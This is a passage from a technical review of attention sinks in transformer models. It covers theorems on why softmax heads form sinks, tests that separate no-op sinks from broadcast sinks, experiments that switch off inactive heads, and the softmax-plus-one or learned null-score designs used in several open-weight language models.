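3. Adding tokens to a softmax never raises the weight of those already present. A token that keeps a tenth of the weight on itself in a long text would therefore keep at least as much in the short one, so the limit on its value still applies. A similar argument covers the weight that one ordinary token gives to another.
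4. If the marker regularly gets less than nearly all the weight, a substantial share of the possible ordinary tokens must have values close to zero. Because their contents vary continuously, two of these tokens will differ by a definite amount in just one entry.
5. Put each of these two tokens between the marker and the same trigger. The correct outputs differ by half the gap between the tokens. But the marker and both tokens contribute almost nothing, so both actual outputs are close to multiples of the trigger's value and lie almost on one line. With at least two content entries to choose from, the proof can pick an entry whose changes point away from this line. The model can't reproduce the difference, so its error can't be small.

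The argument needs one more step for positions after the trigger. When the trigger is the second token, the correct output is the trigger itself, so its value can't be close to zero. Later positions must therefore give it very little weight. Ran-Milo handles these positions by moving the trigger to the end of the text, so that they come before it.

The weaker theorem for models with several layers guarantees only that some layer has a sink, at some position other than the marker's and the trigger's. Its proof tracks how much of the second token survives from layer to layer. If the token puts at least a tenth of its attention weight on itself in each of four layers, at least one part in 10,000 of it reaches the output. With ten layers, the guaranteed part is one in 10 billion, so the proof applies only if the model's error is extremely small. Because of this, and because the theorem's layers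 lack the residual connections that real transformers have, the result is only a limited guide to deep language models.

Ran-Milo's solution without the sum-to-one constraint uses ReLU attention, which sets negative scores to zero and keeps positive ones. Each score is then divided by the number of tokens so far, not counting the marker. The query and key matrices use labels that identify each token as the marker, the trigger or an ordinary token. At the trigger, every token except the marker has a score of 1. If the trigger is in fourth place, the weights are 0, 1/3, 1/3 and 1/3, which give the required average. At any other position, all the scores are zero, so the weights and the output are also zero.

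Ran-Milo also trained models on texts of 16 tokens until no error in a batch exceeded 0.01. On 1,000 test texts with the trigger at the eighth position, a softmax model with one head placed almost all its weight on the marker at every position except the trigger. The weights hardly varied from text to text. A ReLU model solved the task about equally well while placing almost no weight on the marker.

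Ran-Milo also tested models with several heads and layers, this time including the residual connections that the theorem leaves out. In a softmax model with two layers and two heads per layer, every head had a strong sink. With four layers and four heads per layer, every layer had at least one head with a sink, but one head in the last layer gave the marker almost no weight. None of the ReLU models had a sink. These results suggest that the pattern extends beyond the single-layer theorem, though they come from a small artificial task.

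Ran-Milo's task requires an output of zero, and the theorems depend on that requirement. Ordinary training rewards a language model for predicting the next token and doesn't require any individual head to output zero. A head's small unwanted contribution may do no harm, or another head may cancel it. The heads in Gemma and Llama make the task a plausible model of some real heads, but they don't show how many heads work this way. Ran-Milo also suggests that training a model to avoid its sink, while keeping the softmax, might only move the sink to another position, head or layer, but the experiments did not test this.

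Ran-Milo notes that the argument covers any rule whose total weight always stays above some fixed positive number, even if the weights don't sum to one, provided that adding a token never raises the weight of the others. Such a rule with a constant total of 0.2 would need a sink for this task, just as softmax does. ReLU attention doesn't need one because its total weight can fall to zero.

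## Whether attending to a sink amounts to selecting nothing

A head that puts nearly all its weight on a sink selects nothing only if the sink's value vector is close to zero. An attention map can't show whether this is true, because it includes the weights but not the value vectors. Two heads with identical maps can add very different vectors to the residual stream.

### Weight and contribution

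Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, measured a token's contribution to a head's output as its attention weight times the length of its value vector after multiplication by the output matrix. By this measure, a token with 90 per cent of the weight and a value of length 0.1 contributes 0.09, while a token with 5 per cent of the weight and a value of length 4 contributes 0.2.

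They applied the measure to BERT, using the Wikipedia passages that Clark and colleagues had prepared. The separator tokens had large weights, as before, but their contributions were generally small. The weight on a separator and the length of its value had a rank correlation of −0.69, so heads that gave separators more weight tended to give them shorter values. For ordinary words, the correlation was only −0.06. This supports the no-op reading, and it may explain why Clark and colleagues found such small gradients, since changing a token's weight has little effect if its value is close to zero.

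But tokens other than sinks can also have short values. Kobayashi and colleagues also found that common words had shorter values than rare ones, although attention weights were hardly related to word frequency. BERT seems to reduce the contribution of frequent, uninformative words by giving them short values. A short value therefore shows that a token contributes little, but not that the head uses that token as an off switch. Length also doesn't measure the effect on later layers, which may be sensitive to a short vector in a particular direction. Testing for that effect requires changing the values inside a working model.

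### No-op sinks and broadcast sinks

The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* defines a sink partly by its low information content, which comes close to assuming that sinks are empty. Fesser and colleagues define a sink by its attention weight alone and then ask what it does. They distinguish no-op sinks, whose values are close to zero, from broadcast sinks, whose values are large enough to add a shared vector to every token that attends to them.

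Both kinds fit one formula. Let w be the weight that a query gives the sink, $v_s$ the sink's value, and $\bar{o}$ what the head would output if the sink were absent and the other weights grew to fill the gap. The head's actual output is

$$o = (1-w)\,\bar{o} + w\,v_s$$

When w is close to one, the first term almost disappears and the output is close to $v_s$. A no-op sink then gives nearly zero, while a broadcast sink gives nearly the same non-zero vector to every query.

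Fesser and colleagues prove a limit on how large a no-op sink's value can be. Suppose that every query in some set gives the sink at least 1 − ε of its weight, that the head's output for these queries is never longer than δ, and that no value is longer than $V_{\max}$. Then

$$\lVert v_s\rVert \le \frac{\delta+\varepsilon V_{\max}}{1-\varepsilon}$$

This extends the earlier example of a token with 95 per cent of the weight to outputs that are only nearly zero. The other tokens can cancel at most $\varepsilon V_{\max}$ of the sink's contribution, and δ bounds the remainder. But when ε is 0.5 and the longest value has length 1, the limit on the length of the sink's value is at least 1, so it excludes no possible value. A sink with half the weight can have a value as long as any other token's if the other tokens cancel its contribution.

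With a broadcast sink, each query receives nearly the same vector, multiplied by slightly different weights. The head's outputs for all the tokens therefore lie close to a single line, which makes the matrix of outputs approximately rank one. Low rank alone doesn't distinguish the two kinds of sink, so Fesser and colleagues consider both the rank and the length of the sink's value vector.

### Two small tasks with known answers

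To check these signatures, Fesser and colleagues trained small models on tasks that call for one kind of sink or the other. In one version of the no-op task, a single-head layer with a residual connection receives 32 tokens. It must leave some of them unchanged, which requires a no-op, and turn the rest into zeros, which requires the head to cancel what is already in the residual stream. The first token is the same in every sequence and doesn't count towards the error, so the model can use it as a sink.

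The tokens that required a no-op put 99.3 per cent of their attention weight on this first token, and the others put 1.2 per cent on it. Its value vector had a length of 0.063 after multiplication by the output matrix, compared with 7.872 for ordinary tokens. The researchers then altered the trained model and measured the task error and the average change in the output.

| Change to the sink | Task error | Output change where a no-op is needed | Output change elsewhere |
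|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.019 | 0 | 0 |
| Set its value to zero | 0.019 | 0.008 | 0.001 |
| Give it an ordinary token's value | 0.500 | 0.979 | 0.081 |
| Remove all attention to it | 0.144 | 0.500 | 0.081 |

Setting the sink's value to zero leaves an output of $(1-w)\bar{o}$, which is still tiny because the sink's attention weight $w$ is about 0.99. Removing attention to the sink and rescaling the remaining weights to sum to one leaves $\bar{o}$, an average of ordinary values. The sink's value therefore adds almost nothing to the output, but the head needs the sink to take up most of the attention weight and keep the output small.

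Sinks formed fastest when about half the tokens needed a no-op, but they also formed when only a tenth did. They appeared even when the task required the head to shrink its output for some tokens, but not to zero. So training can favour a sink even without the exact zero that Ran-Milo's theorems require.

In the broadcast task, a two-layer model must find the source token, which is the one that points furthest along a fixed direction, and add a rotated copy of it to every token. The source's position varies between sequences. The trained model gave the source 93 per cent of the attention weight in the first layer and 97 per cent in the second. The model's output depended on the source's value in the second layer, even though the attention pattern looks much like a no-op sink. Setting that value to zero raised the error from 0.048 to 3.07, while zeroing another token's value left it at 0.049.

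The researchers also replaced the source's value with the source's value from a different sequence. In the second layer, this transferred the other sequence's content to every token, and the error measured against the answer with the transplanted content fell from 1.91 to 0.23. Inserting the value of an ordinary token from the other sequence disturbed the output about as much but left an error of 2.12. In the first layer, transplanting the source's value reduced the error only to 1.87, although setting that value to zero had raised the error on the original task to 4.37. The computation therefore depended on the first layer's sink, but that sink did not directly carry the content that the model broadcast. Zeroing a value can show that later layers depend on it, but a transplant better tests what information it carries.

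### Both kinds in trained vision models

Fesser and colleagues found both kinds of sink in DINOv2-G, a large vision transformer. Sinks in its early and middle layers mostly had values less than a fifth of the usual length. Sinks in its deeper layers had values of ordinary length and outputs that lay close to a single line. The same division appeared in other vision models. In the smaller DINOv2-L, sinks were concentrated in particular heads. Some heads had a sink for nearly 80 per cent of images, while neighbouring heads never had one.

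The division also appeared in vision transformers with registers, which are extra learned tokens that don't correspond to any part of the image. The registers absorbed most of the attention that had gone to sinks elsewhere. Most of them had small values, and a minority broadcast.

Changing the values confirmed that the two kinds have different effects. Removing the values of small-valued sinks had little effect, as already described, but zeroing a broadcast sink's value, or removing attention to it, substantially altered the final representations of the image patches. Replacing a broadcast sink's value with that of a sink from another image had much less effect than replacing it with an ordinary value.

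The broadcast sinks in these tests therefore added much the same vector for every image, unlike the source token in the small task. They worked more like a learned bias than a message. A head that attends to such a sink selects almost nothing specific to the image, but it isn't off, because later layers depend on the vector it adds.

### How a gate changed the mixture

If no-op sinks exist because a head cannot directly switch itself off, a model whose heads can do so should have fewer of them. A gate, which is a learned factor that can scale a head's output towards zero, makes this possible. Fesser and colleagues trained one vision transformer with gates and one without, each for 50 passes through the training images.

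They then counted sinks in 1,984 images. Under a loose rule, a head has a sink if at least 90 per cent of its queries give half or more of their weight to the same token. Under a strict rule, every query must do so. Under both rules, they classed a sink as no-op if its value was at most a fifth as long as the average for the other tokens, and as broadcast if it was at least half as long. The table shows the number of sinks per image.

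| Model | No-op, loose rule | Broadcast, loose rule | No-op, strict rule | Broadcast, strict rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without gates | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| With gates | 0.00 | 3.80 | 0.00 | 1.56 |

The no-op sinks disappeared, as the no-op account predicts, but the evidence is thin. There was only one model of each type, and under the strict rule there were hardly any no-op sinks to begin with. The rise in broadcast sinks is much larger and appears under both rules.

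Fesser and colleagues interpret this rise as a shift of shared computation into broadcast sinks, but it may also have a simpler cause in how they classify sinks. They classify each sink by its value, which the head uses before the gate acts. In a gated model, a sink can have an ordinary value and still add nothing, because the gate removes the result. Training then need not keep the sink's value small, and some of the 3.80 "broadcast" sinks may belong to heads whose output the gate removes.

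The researchers also trained a gated model with a separate pathway for shared information and a penalty on head outputs that were the same for every token. This reduced broadcast sinks to 0.53 per image. But both the penalty and the sink count were applied to outputs before the gate, so the penalty would have discouraged such sinks whether or not the gate suppressed their contributions. To distinguish the two explanations, the researchers would need to zero the sinks' values in the gated model, as they did in the ungated ones.

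### How many heads can a language model do without?

The clearest evidence on language models comes from switching heads off. In *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (2025), Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues tested 14 models from the Llama, OLMo-2 and Qwen2.5 families, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. For each input, they picked out heads that seemed inactive, set those heads' outputs to zero and recorded the model's answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. A head switched off for one question could therefore stay on for another.

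They compared six ways of identifying an inactive head. Two used attention weights, measuring either the average weight on the first token or how concentrated the weights are on a few tokens. Two used the length of the value vectors, either the first token's or the average. The last two used the length of the head's output, either at the last token or averaged over all tokens. They also tried each measure relative to the other heads in the same layer, for 12 measures in all. The table gives the largest share of heads they could switch off while keeping accuracy within 1 per cent of the original.

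| Model | Chosen by weight on the first token | Chosen by the best other measure |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.6 per cent | 17.1 per cent |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 1.5 per cent | 19.5 per cent |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.3 per cent | 7.5 per cent |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 11.0 per cent | 9.9 per cent |
| Average of all 14 models | 4.6 per cent | 12.2 per cent |

The most reliable measure was the average length of a head's output relative to its layer. It came first in 8 of the 14 models and among the top three in 13. The advantage in the table is somewhat inflated, because the last column uses the best of 11 measures for each model, chosen after the results were known. Regardless of that choice, strong attention to the first token is a poor guide to which heads can be removed from a model, especially in the OLMo-2 family.

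Barbero and colleagues' count of strong sinks supports the same conclusion. They found them in 46 per cent of the heads in Llama 3.1 8B. If all those heads were doing nothing, it should be possible to switch off nearly half of the model's heads. Even with their best measure, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues could remove only 17 per cent before accuracy fell by more than their margin. The two groups used different texts, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the gap is large.

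This gap can arise even if the start marker's value carries no information, because a head may attend to an empty sink at most positions and do something essential at a few. Zeroing the head's output throughout a text removes the essential outputs along with the idle ones. Some heads also produce small outputs without relying on the first token, by attending to several tokens with small values or by combining values that cancel. In Llama-3.1-8B, when small output and high attention to the first token were each used to flag about a tenth of the heads, they flagged mostly different heads.

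Keeping accuracy within 1 per cent also does not show that nothing changed. A multiple-choice test records only which answer a model ranks highest, so the underlying probabilities can change a good deal without affecting the score.

### Reference points, compression and rescaling

In *What are you sinking?*, Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2025) propose another account of sinks, based on the shape of the model's representations. They suggest that sinks are reference points, like the origin of a coordinate system, that let a model relate tokens to one another consistently. They distinguish three arrangements, which they link to how each model encodes position. Llama and Gemma use the first token, Qwen 2.5 and Phi-2 spread the role over several tokens, and BERT uses tokens at both ends of the text.

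This account competes with the no-op account if the sink's value provides the reference. In Ruscio and colleagues' equations, a token is oriented by adding the reference token's value, multiplied by its weight, so a value close to zero can't provide much orientation. If the key provides the reference instead, the accounts are compatible. A key that gives nearly the same score to every query is a fixed point of comparison, and a no-op sink supplies a threshold in the same way.

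Ruscio and colleagues' evidence doesn't show which of these versions is right. They analyse the pattern of connections in attention maps and how the statistics of the weights change when they delete the sinks, but they don't set a sink's value to zero and trace the effect through the model. They do compare the direction of the reference token's value with the direction in which other tokens' vectors change, and the cosine between the two averaged 0.97 in the first layer of a small Llama model. But a cosine ignores length, so it can be high even when the value is tiny. They also argue that the sum-to-one constraint makes reference points mathematically necessary, which is too strong, since equal weights on every token also satisfy the constraint.

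A second account connects sinks with compression. In the middle layers of many language models, the vectors of all the tokens in a text vary mainly along one direction. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) traces both this compression and the sinks to massive activations at the first token, and proves that one very long vector is enough to produce the compression. Suppose the first of 1,000 tokens has a vector of length 1,000 and the others have vectors of length 1. The squared lengths add up to 1,000,999, and the first token contributes 99.9 per cent of that. At least that share therefore lies along a single direction, even if the other 999 vectors point in unrelated directions. Compression in this sense need not mean that the ordinary tokens have lost information.

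They tested the connection in LLaMA3 8B by removing what the first feed-forward layer adds to the start marker. The massive activation disappeared, and so did most of the compression. In the affected layers, the share of heads with a sink on the marker fell from at least 85 per cent to zero. The test establishes a causal link within that trained model, although sinks can also form without massive activations.

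The compression account is compatible with the no-op account, and Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues describe the sinks as approximate no-ops. They propose that early layers mix information broadly, middle layers use sinks to stop the mixing, and late layers refine the prediction. This proposal explains where sinks come from and how deep in the model they appear. But removing the massive activation changes the vector the model uses to compute both the sink's key and its value, so the test can't show whether the value was empty.

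The third account, in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), is that extreme values serve to rescale everything else. In a softmax, a sink's high score enlarges the denominator and so reduces every other weight. RMSNorm, a common form of layer normalisation, has a similar effect because it divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries. The vector (1, 1, 1, 1) has a root mean square of 1 and is unchanged. If the last entry becomes 100, the root mean square rises to about 50 and the other entries each shrink to 0.02. Qiu and colleagues call such persistently large entries residual sinks.

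A no-op is the extreme case of rescaling. If a sink's value is zero, the head's output is $(1-w)\bar{o}$. A sink with 30 per cent of the weight therefore reduces the output to 70 per cent of what it would otherwise be, and one with 99 per cent reduces it to 1 per cent. An empty sink can thus scale the output by degrees rather than only turn it on or off, and many heads may use the middle of this range. This account conflicts with the view that sinks and other extreme numbers are merely defects of training.

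One kind of rescaling can occur without the other. GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI, uses learned sinks that are outside the text, and Qiu and colleagues found no attention sinks on its real tokens. They found weaker attention sinks in Qwen3-Next, which has gates, than in the other models they examined. Both models still had residual sinks. Giving heads another way to reduce their output seems to remove much of the need for attention sinks, but not the need for large entries in the residual stream.

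These accounts mostly concern sinks at the first token or at other special tokens. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) reports another class of sinks in some language models, with different properties from the sink on the start marker, and leaves open how they affect generated text. Evidence that the start marker is empty therefore doesn't show that all sinks are empty.

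### A test for an empty sink

Attending to a sink selects nothing for a query only if removing the sink's value changes nothing downstream. The test is to keep all the attention weights fixed, set the sink's value to zero for that query and run the rest of the model. The head's output then changes by $w\,v_s$, the sink's weight times its value, and any difference in later layers or in the prediction comes from that change. Deleting the sink from the softmax is a different test, because it shifts the sink's weight to the other tokens, which can disrupt the model even if the sink's value is zero.

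The test has to apply to one query at a time, since the same head may be off for one token and on for the next. Passing it is necessary but not sufficient to show that the head selects nothing. A sink with 60 per cent of the weight and a value of zero passes, but the head may still add something important with the remaining 40 per cent, so the head's whole output for that query must be dispensable too.

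In Fesser and colleagues' vision models, attending to a small-valued sink comes close to selecting nothing, but attending to a broadcast sink does not. In language models, Guo and colleagues and Sandoval-Segura and colleagues zeroed the outputs of whole heads across a text. Their results show that a model can do without some heads in some contexts, which is good evidence that those heads are inactive there, but they don't isolate what the sink itself contributes.

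## Adding a null option to the softmax

Softmax-plus-one, the change that Miller proposed in 2023, adds 1 to the denominator of the softmax:

$$\tilde{a}_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{1+\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

The weights on the tokens now total less than one, and the total approaches zero when all the scores are very low. A head can then output almost nothing without placing its weight on a sink.

### One more candidate with score 0 and value 0

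The exponential of 0 is 1, so the extra 1 in the denominator is what a token with a score of 0 would add. Softmax-plus-one is therefore ordinary softmax over the tokens and a null option, whose score is always 0 and whose value is a vector of zeros. The weights, including the null option's, still sum to one, but the null option's weight adds nothing to the output. Miller first considered calling the function "ghostmax", after this invisible candidate.

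| Scores | Standard softmax | Softmax-plus-one | Weight on the null option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | 0.610, 0.225, 0.083 | 0.083 |
| 5, 5, 5 | 0.333 each | 0.333 each | 0.002 |
| −10, −10, −10 | 0.333 each | 0.00005 each | 0.9999 |

The ratio between any two tokens' weights is the same under both formulas, but the overall level of the scores, which standard softmax discards, now affects the result. A key bias shifts all of a query's scores equally, so it cancels in standard softmax, but with the null option it can raise or lower the total weight on the tokens. The first token can attend only to itself, so its weight was always one, but it can now be anything between zero and one. The null option also adds a zero to the values being averaged, so the head's output can approach zero whatever the tokens' values are.

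Softmax-plus-one also falls outside Ran-Milo's theorem, which covers only rules whose total weight stays above some fixed positive number. In the trigger task, a head could give every token a score of −20 at ordinary positions, which makes the output almost zero. At the trigger, it could give the marker −20 and every other token 20, which produces almost exactly the required average. The marker's value can then be anything, because the marker never receives much weight.

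To test the idea without rewriting the attention code, Miller suggested putting a vector of zeros at the start of every text and removing all biases from the network, including any that encode position. The zeros then pass through each layer unchanged, so their key gives every query a score of 0 and their value adds nothing. The model would still need retraining.

Programmers who do rewrite the code have to adjust the usual protection against overflow, which subtracts the largest score from every score. If a program turns scores of −10, −10 and −10 into 0, 0 and 0 but leaves the 1 in the denominator alone, the three tokens together get 75 per cent of the weight instead of almost none. The formula in Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) avoids this by subtracting the same number from the null option's score.

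### Softmax multiplied by a gate

Let Z be the sum of the exponentials of the tokens' scores. The total weight on the tokens is

$$\frac{Z}{1+Z} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\ln Z}} = \sigma(\ln Z)$$

Here σ is the sigmoid, a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and ln Z is the log-sum-exp of the scores. Each token's weight is its standard softmax weight multiplied by this total:

$$\tilde{a}_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{Z}\cdot\frac{Z}{1+Z} = a_i\,\sigma(\ln Z)$$

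So softmax-plus-one is standard softmax followed by a gate on the head's output. If the null option has a score of b instead of 0, the gate becomes σ(ln Z − b). *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) proves this more general identity. As b falls towards minus infinity, the gate approaches 1 and the output approaches that of standard softmax.

Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, derive the same expression for an ordinary first-token sink, with the sink's score in place of b and a log-sum-exp over the other tokens. The derivation assumes that the sink's value is zero. To check this, they set the first token's value to zero in trained language models and report a negligible loss of performance.

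The two kinds of sink still differ in that a query can lower the first token's score, which comes from a dot product with the query, whereas the null option's score is the same for every query. *Affine-Scaled Attention* objects that this leaves the model little freedom to adapt the attenuation to the context. The objection is too strong if it means that the gate is fixed, since ln Z depends on the query and every key. But the scores that open the gate also determine how the weight is divided. Doubling a query turns scores of 2, 1 and 0 into 4, 2 and 0, which opens the gate further and concentrates more of the weight on the highest-scoring token. To change the gate alone, the query has to add the same amount to every score, which a key bias would allow.

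### A threshold for pooled evidence

The gate compares the null score with the log-sum-exp of all the token scores, which can be far higher than the highest single score. Under softmax-plus-one, a single token with a score of −3 gets about 5 per cent of the weight, so the head is nearly off, but a thousand such tokens together get 98 per cent.

| Tokens scoring −3 | Total weight on tokens | Weight on each | Score one token would need for the same total |
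|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7 per cent | 4.7 per cent | −3 |
| 10 | 33 per cent | 3.3 per cent | −0.7 |
| 100 | 83 per cent | 0.83 per cent | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 98 per cent | 0.098 per cent | 3.9 |

None of the thousand tokens matches the query well, yet the head outputs nearly the full average of their values. The threshold therefore applies to the combined evidence from all the tokens rather than to the best match. This can be useful when many weak matches together indicate something, such as the general topic of a text, but it is a poor way to detect that nothing in the text is relevant.

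The null option doesn't filter out poor matches when there is a good one, either. Suppose one token scores 3 and a thousand others score −3. The good token gets 28 per cent of the weight, the poor ones share 70 per cent, and the null option gets the remaining 1 or 2 per cent. Standard softmax would give the good token 29 per cent. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* describes the gate as keeping a noisy layer from writing to the residual stream, but a layer whose noise consists of many mediocre scores can pass the gate easily.

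Raising the null score b doesn't solve the problem for texts of every length. To limit a thousand tokens, each scoring −3, to a combined 5 per cent of the weight, b would have to be about 6.9, and then a lone token with a score of 3 would get only 2 per cent. The null option needs the same lead over the other tokens as a first-token sink does, and the required lead grows with the length of the text. With a null option, the model doesn't have to reserve a real token as a sink, but the head must still push the other scores far below the null score.

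### The outside option

Miller introduces softmax partly through economists' models of consumer choice, in which it gives the probability that a buyer picks each product. Miller describes softmax as forcing a choice among the alternatives, whether they are energy states or cars. Economists had long allowed for buyers who choose none of the cars by including an outside option in their models, which stands for buying none of the products and usually has a utility of 0. The softmax-plus-one formula, with utilities in place of scores, then gives the probability of choosing product i. Miller wrote that nobody seemed to have tried the change in attention, but the formula was already standard in economics.

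The economic model also explains why the evidence pools. Each product's appeal to a given buyer is its utility plus a random term, and the buyer picks the option with the highest total. If the random terms follow a Gumbel distribution, the softmax formula gives the exact probability of each choice. A product with a utility of −3 then beats the outside option about 5 per cent of the time. With a thousand such products, each with its own random term, at least one beats it 98 per cent of the time. Similarly, the gate σ(ln Z) is the probability that at least one token would beat the null option if tokens competed in this way. An attention head instead averages the values of all the tokens, using the softmax probabilities as weights, without adding random terms or picking a winner.

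In a choice model, only differences in utility matter, so economists can set the outside option's utility to 0 and measure the others relative to it. Fixing the null score at 0 can be more restrictive in an attention head. The token scores are dot products that also have to encode which token matches best, and a head without a key bias may have no easy way to raise or lower them all together. If the null score is learned instead, training can set the threshold directly.

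### Learned null scores in open models

In August 2025, OpenAI released two open-weight models whose heads learn their own null scores. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), each head has a learned bias in the denominator of the softmax, which lets it "pay no attention to any tokens". That wording is slightly too strong, because every weight remains positive. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the report on a later pair of models with the same feature, says more accurately that each head can adjust its total attention to near 0.

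The larger gpt-oss model has 36 layers with 64 query heads each, so one null score per head accounts for only 2,304 of its roughly 117 billion parameters. Half of its layers attend to a window of 128 tokens and the other half to the whole text, up to 131,072 tokens. The log-sum-exp of n scores can exceed the highest score by at most ln n, which is 4.9 for a full window and 11.8 for the longest text. A fixed null score should therefore act as a more consistent threshold in the windowed layers.

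Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash copies the gpt-oss design but relies even more on windowed attention, with 39 of its 48 layers attending to only 128 tokens. Xiaomi tested the null score on a smaller model with 32 billion parameters, trained on 250 billion tokens. The table gives the scores of three versions on tests of general knowledge (MMLU and TriviaQA), reasoning (BBH) and mathematics (GSM8K and MATH).

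| Version | MMLU | TriviaQA | BBH | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All layers attend to the whole text | 57.3 | 53.2 | 54.7 | 34.2 | 9.5 |
| Mostly 128-token windows, no null score | 54.9 | 52.8 | 52.4 | 36.9 | 8.9 |
| Mostly 128-token windows, learned null score | 58.3 | 53.7 | 56.1 | 36.9 | 10.3 |

Adding the null score raised four of the five results and left GSM8K unchanged. The gains of more than three points on MMLU and BBH are large enough to matter, though Xiaomi gives a single result for each version. Xiaomi also reports that the third version beat the first on several tests with long texts. It gives no results on those tests for the version without the null score, so those gains may come from the windows.

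DeepSeek-V4, whose largest model has 1.6 trillion parameters and accepts texts of a million tokens, gives each attention head one learned null score. This score enters the softmax alongside the scores for a window of recent tokens and for compressed entries, each of which represents a block of tokens. Some layers use only a limited number of the compressed entries. Compression and selection both reduce the number of weak scores that can add up, though DeepSeek adopted them to save computation and memory.

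MiniMax, another Chinese developer, tested the gpt-oss design in a pilot model with 10 billion parameters and decided against it (*MiniMax Sparse Attention*, 2026). In some heads, the null option absorbed most of the weight that had gone to the first token. In several others, particularly those whose null option received little weight, the first token remained a sink. The null option also didn't consistently improve the prediction of text from tasks for AI agents, and MiniMax judged that it wasn't worth the extra parameters and complexity.

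The difference between Xiaomi's result and MiniMax's may come from which tokens a head can reach. With a 128-token window, the first token soon falls out of range, so a head can't use it as a sink and needs a substitute among ordinary words. A null option is always available. MiniMax's design selects blocks of tokens from anywhere in the text, and the selector learned to include the first block in every layer and head, so the null option duplicates a sink the model can already form. The two companies' models differ in many other ways, so this explanation needs a direct test.

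### Softmax-plus-one and the OrthoAdam optimiser

In *From Attention to Activation*, Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) tested Miller's formula with the null score fixed at 0. They trained GPT-2-style models with 60 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and one Llama-style model with 130 million, on English web text. Most of these models were trained on texts of at most 256 tokens, which limited the total weight that many weak scores could add up to.

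The simplest comparison used two GPT-2 models that differed only in the softmax. The first token received 46 per cent of all the attention weight with standard softmax and 4 per cent with softmax-plus-one. The models performed equally well.

They then combined the formula with a new optimiser, OrthoAdam. Adam, the usual algorithm for training language models, sets the size of each parameter's updates using running averages of its gradient and squared gradient. Kaul and colleagues suspected that treating parameters separately in this way lets a few grow very large, which produces the extreme activations in the residual stream. OrthoAdam first rotates the gradients with a fixed random matrix, computes the averages in the rotated coordinates and rotates the resulting update back. The first rotation spreads an unusual gradient in one coordinate over many.

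The best-known figure from this work is a fall from 65 to 3.3 per cent in attention to the first token. It measures how often the first token received more weight than any other token, across every query in every head, not the share of the weight it received. The figure comes from the largest model, which the researchers trained only with both changes or with neither. Results from the smaller models separate the effects of the two changes. These are the results for GPT-2 with 130 million parameters. Kurtosis measures how extreme the largest activations are compared with the rest and is about 3 for a normal distribution. Perplexity measures prediction error, so lower is better.

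| Changes | First token gets the most weight | Kurtosis at the first token | Kurtosis at other tokens | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 53 per cent | 514.9 | 141.5 | 22.9 |
| Softmax-plus-one only | 2 per cent | 175.4 | 144.2 | 22.7 |
| OrthoAdam only | 42 per cent | 446.4 | 20.2 | 23.1 |
| Both | 2 per cent | 10.1 | 7.3 | 22.8 |

Softmax-plus-one accounts for nearly all of the fall in attention to the first token. OrthoAdam alone reduced that attention only from 53 to 42 per cent.

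### Miller's prediction about outliers

Miller cared about sinks mainly because of these extreme activations, or outliers, which make models hard to compress. He claimed to be "99.44% sure" that softmax-plus-one would end the feedback loop that produces them. The idea of this loop came from *Quantizable Transformers* (2023), in which Bondarenko and colleagues argue that a head needs very large differences between its scores to do nothing, and that earlier layers have to produce enormous activations to supply them. Because softmax never outputs an exact zero, training always rewards slightly larger differences, so the outliers keep growing.

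With Adam, Miller's change reduced the outliers at the first token by about two-thirds but had no effect on those at other tokens, so the prediction failed as stated. The mechanism that Bondarenko and colleagues describe may partly explain why. Softmax-plus-one never outputs an exact zero either, so lowering the scores of a head that is nearly off can still help a little.

Kaul and colleagues go further and conclude that outliers and attention to the first token are "disjoint phenomena", but their own results don't support complete separation. In the table, OrthoAdam alone leaves a kurtosis of 446.4 at the first token, and adding softmax-plus-one reduces it to 10.1. In the Llama-style model, OrthoAdam alone barely changed the outliers, while the two changes together nearly eliminated them. In a further set of shorter training runs, a GPT-2 model with both changes had a kurtosis of 3.0, which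 rose to 323.0 when the researchers restored standard softmax and kept OrthoAdam. It rose to 188.4 when they kept both changes but replaced their simplified normalisation with the usual kind.

In these models, the null option was one of several changes needed to remove the outliers. Qiu and colleagues found that gpt-oss still has very large entries in its residual stream, which suggests that a null option is not enough by itself in much bigger models either. The formula does not guarantee that outliers will disappear. *Attention Sinks and Outliers in Attention Residuals* (2026) proves that softmax-plus-one shrinks the tokens' contributions while keeping their proportions, but treats its effect on outliers as an empirical question.

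The full combination did bring the practical benefit Miller hoped for. When Kaul and colleagues stored the weights of their largest standard model with 4 bits per number, its perplexity rose from 13.4 to 3,578, while the modified model's rose only from 13.3 to 13.6. They compressed only models with both changes or neither, so the result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the null option.

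### Abstaining or choosing "none"

The two ways of writing the formula suggest different descriptions of a head that is off. If the null option is a candidate, the weights always sum to one, and sometimes nearly all of the weight goes to "none". If the formula is a gate, the weights sum to less than one, and the total can be close to zero. The outputs are identical for every input, so measuring the head's output can't favour either description.

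The null option differs from an ordinary candidate in two ways. Its score is the same for every query, so it serves only as a baseline for the other scores. Its value is zero, so it adds nothing to the head's output, not even a signal that no token matched. A later layer could use the missing output as information, as in the construction that marks the first position of a text, but it couldn't distinguish this case from one where the head attended to several tokens whose values cancelled.

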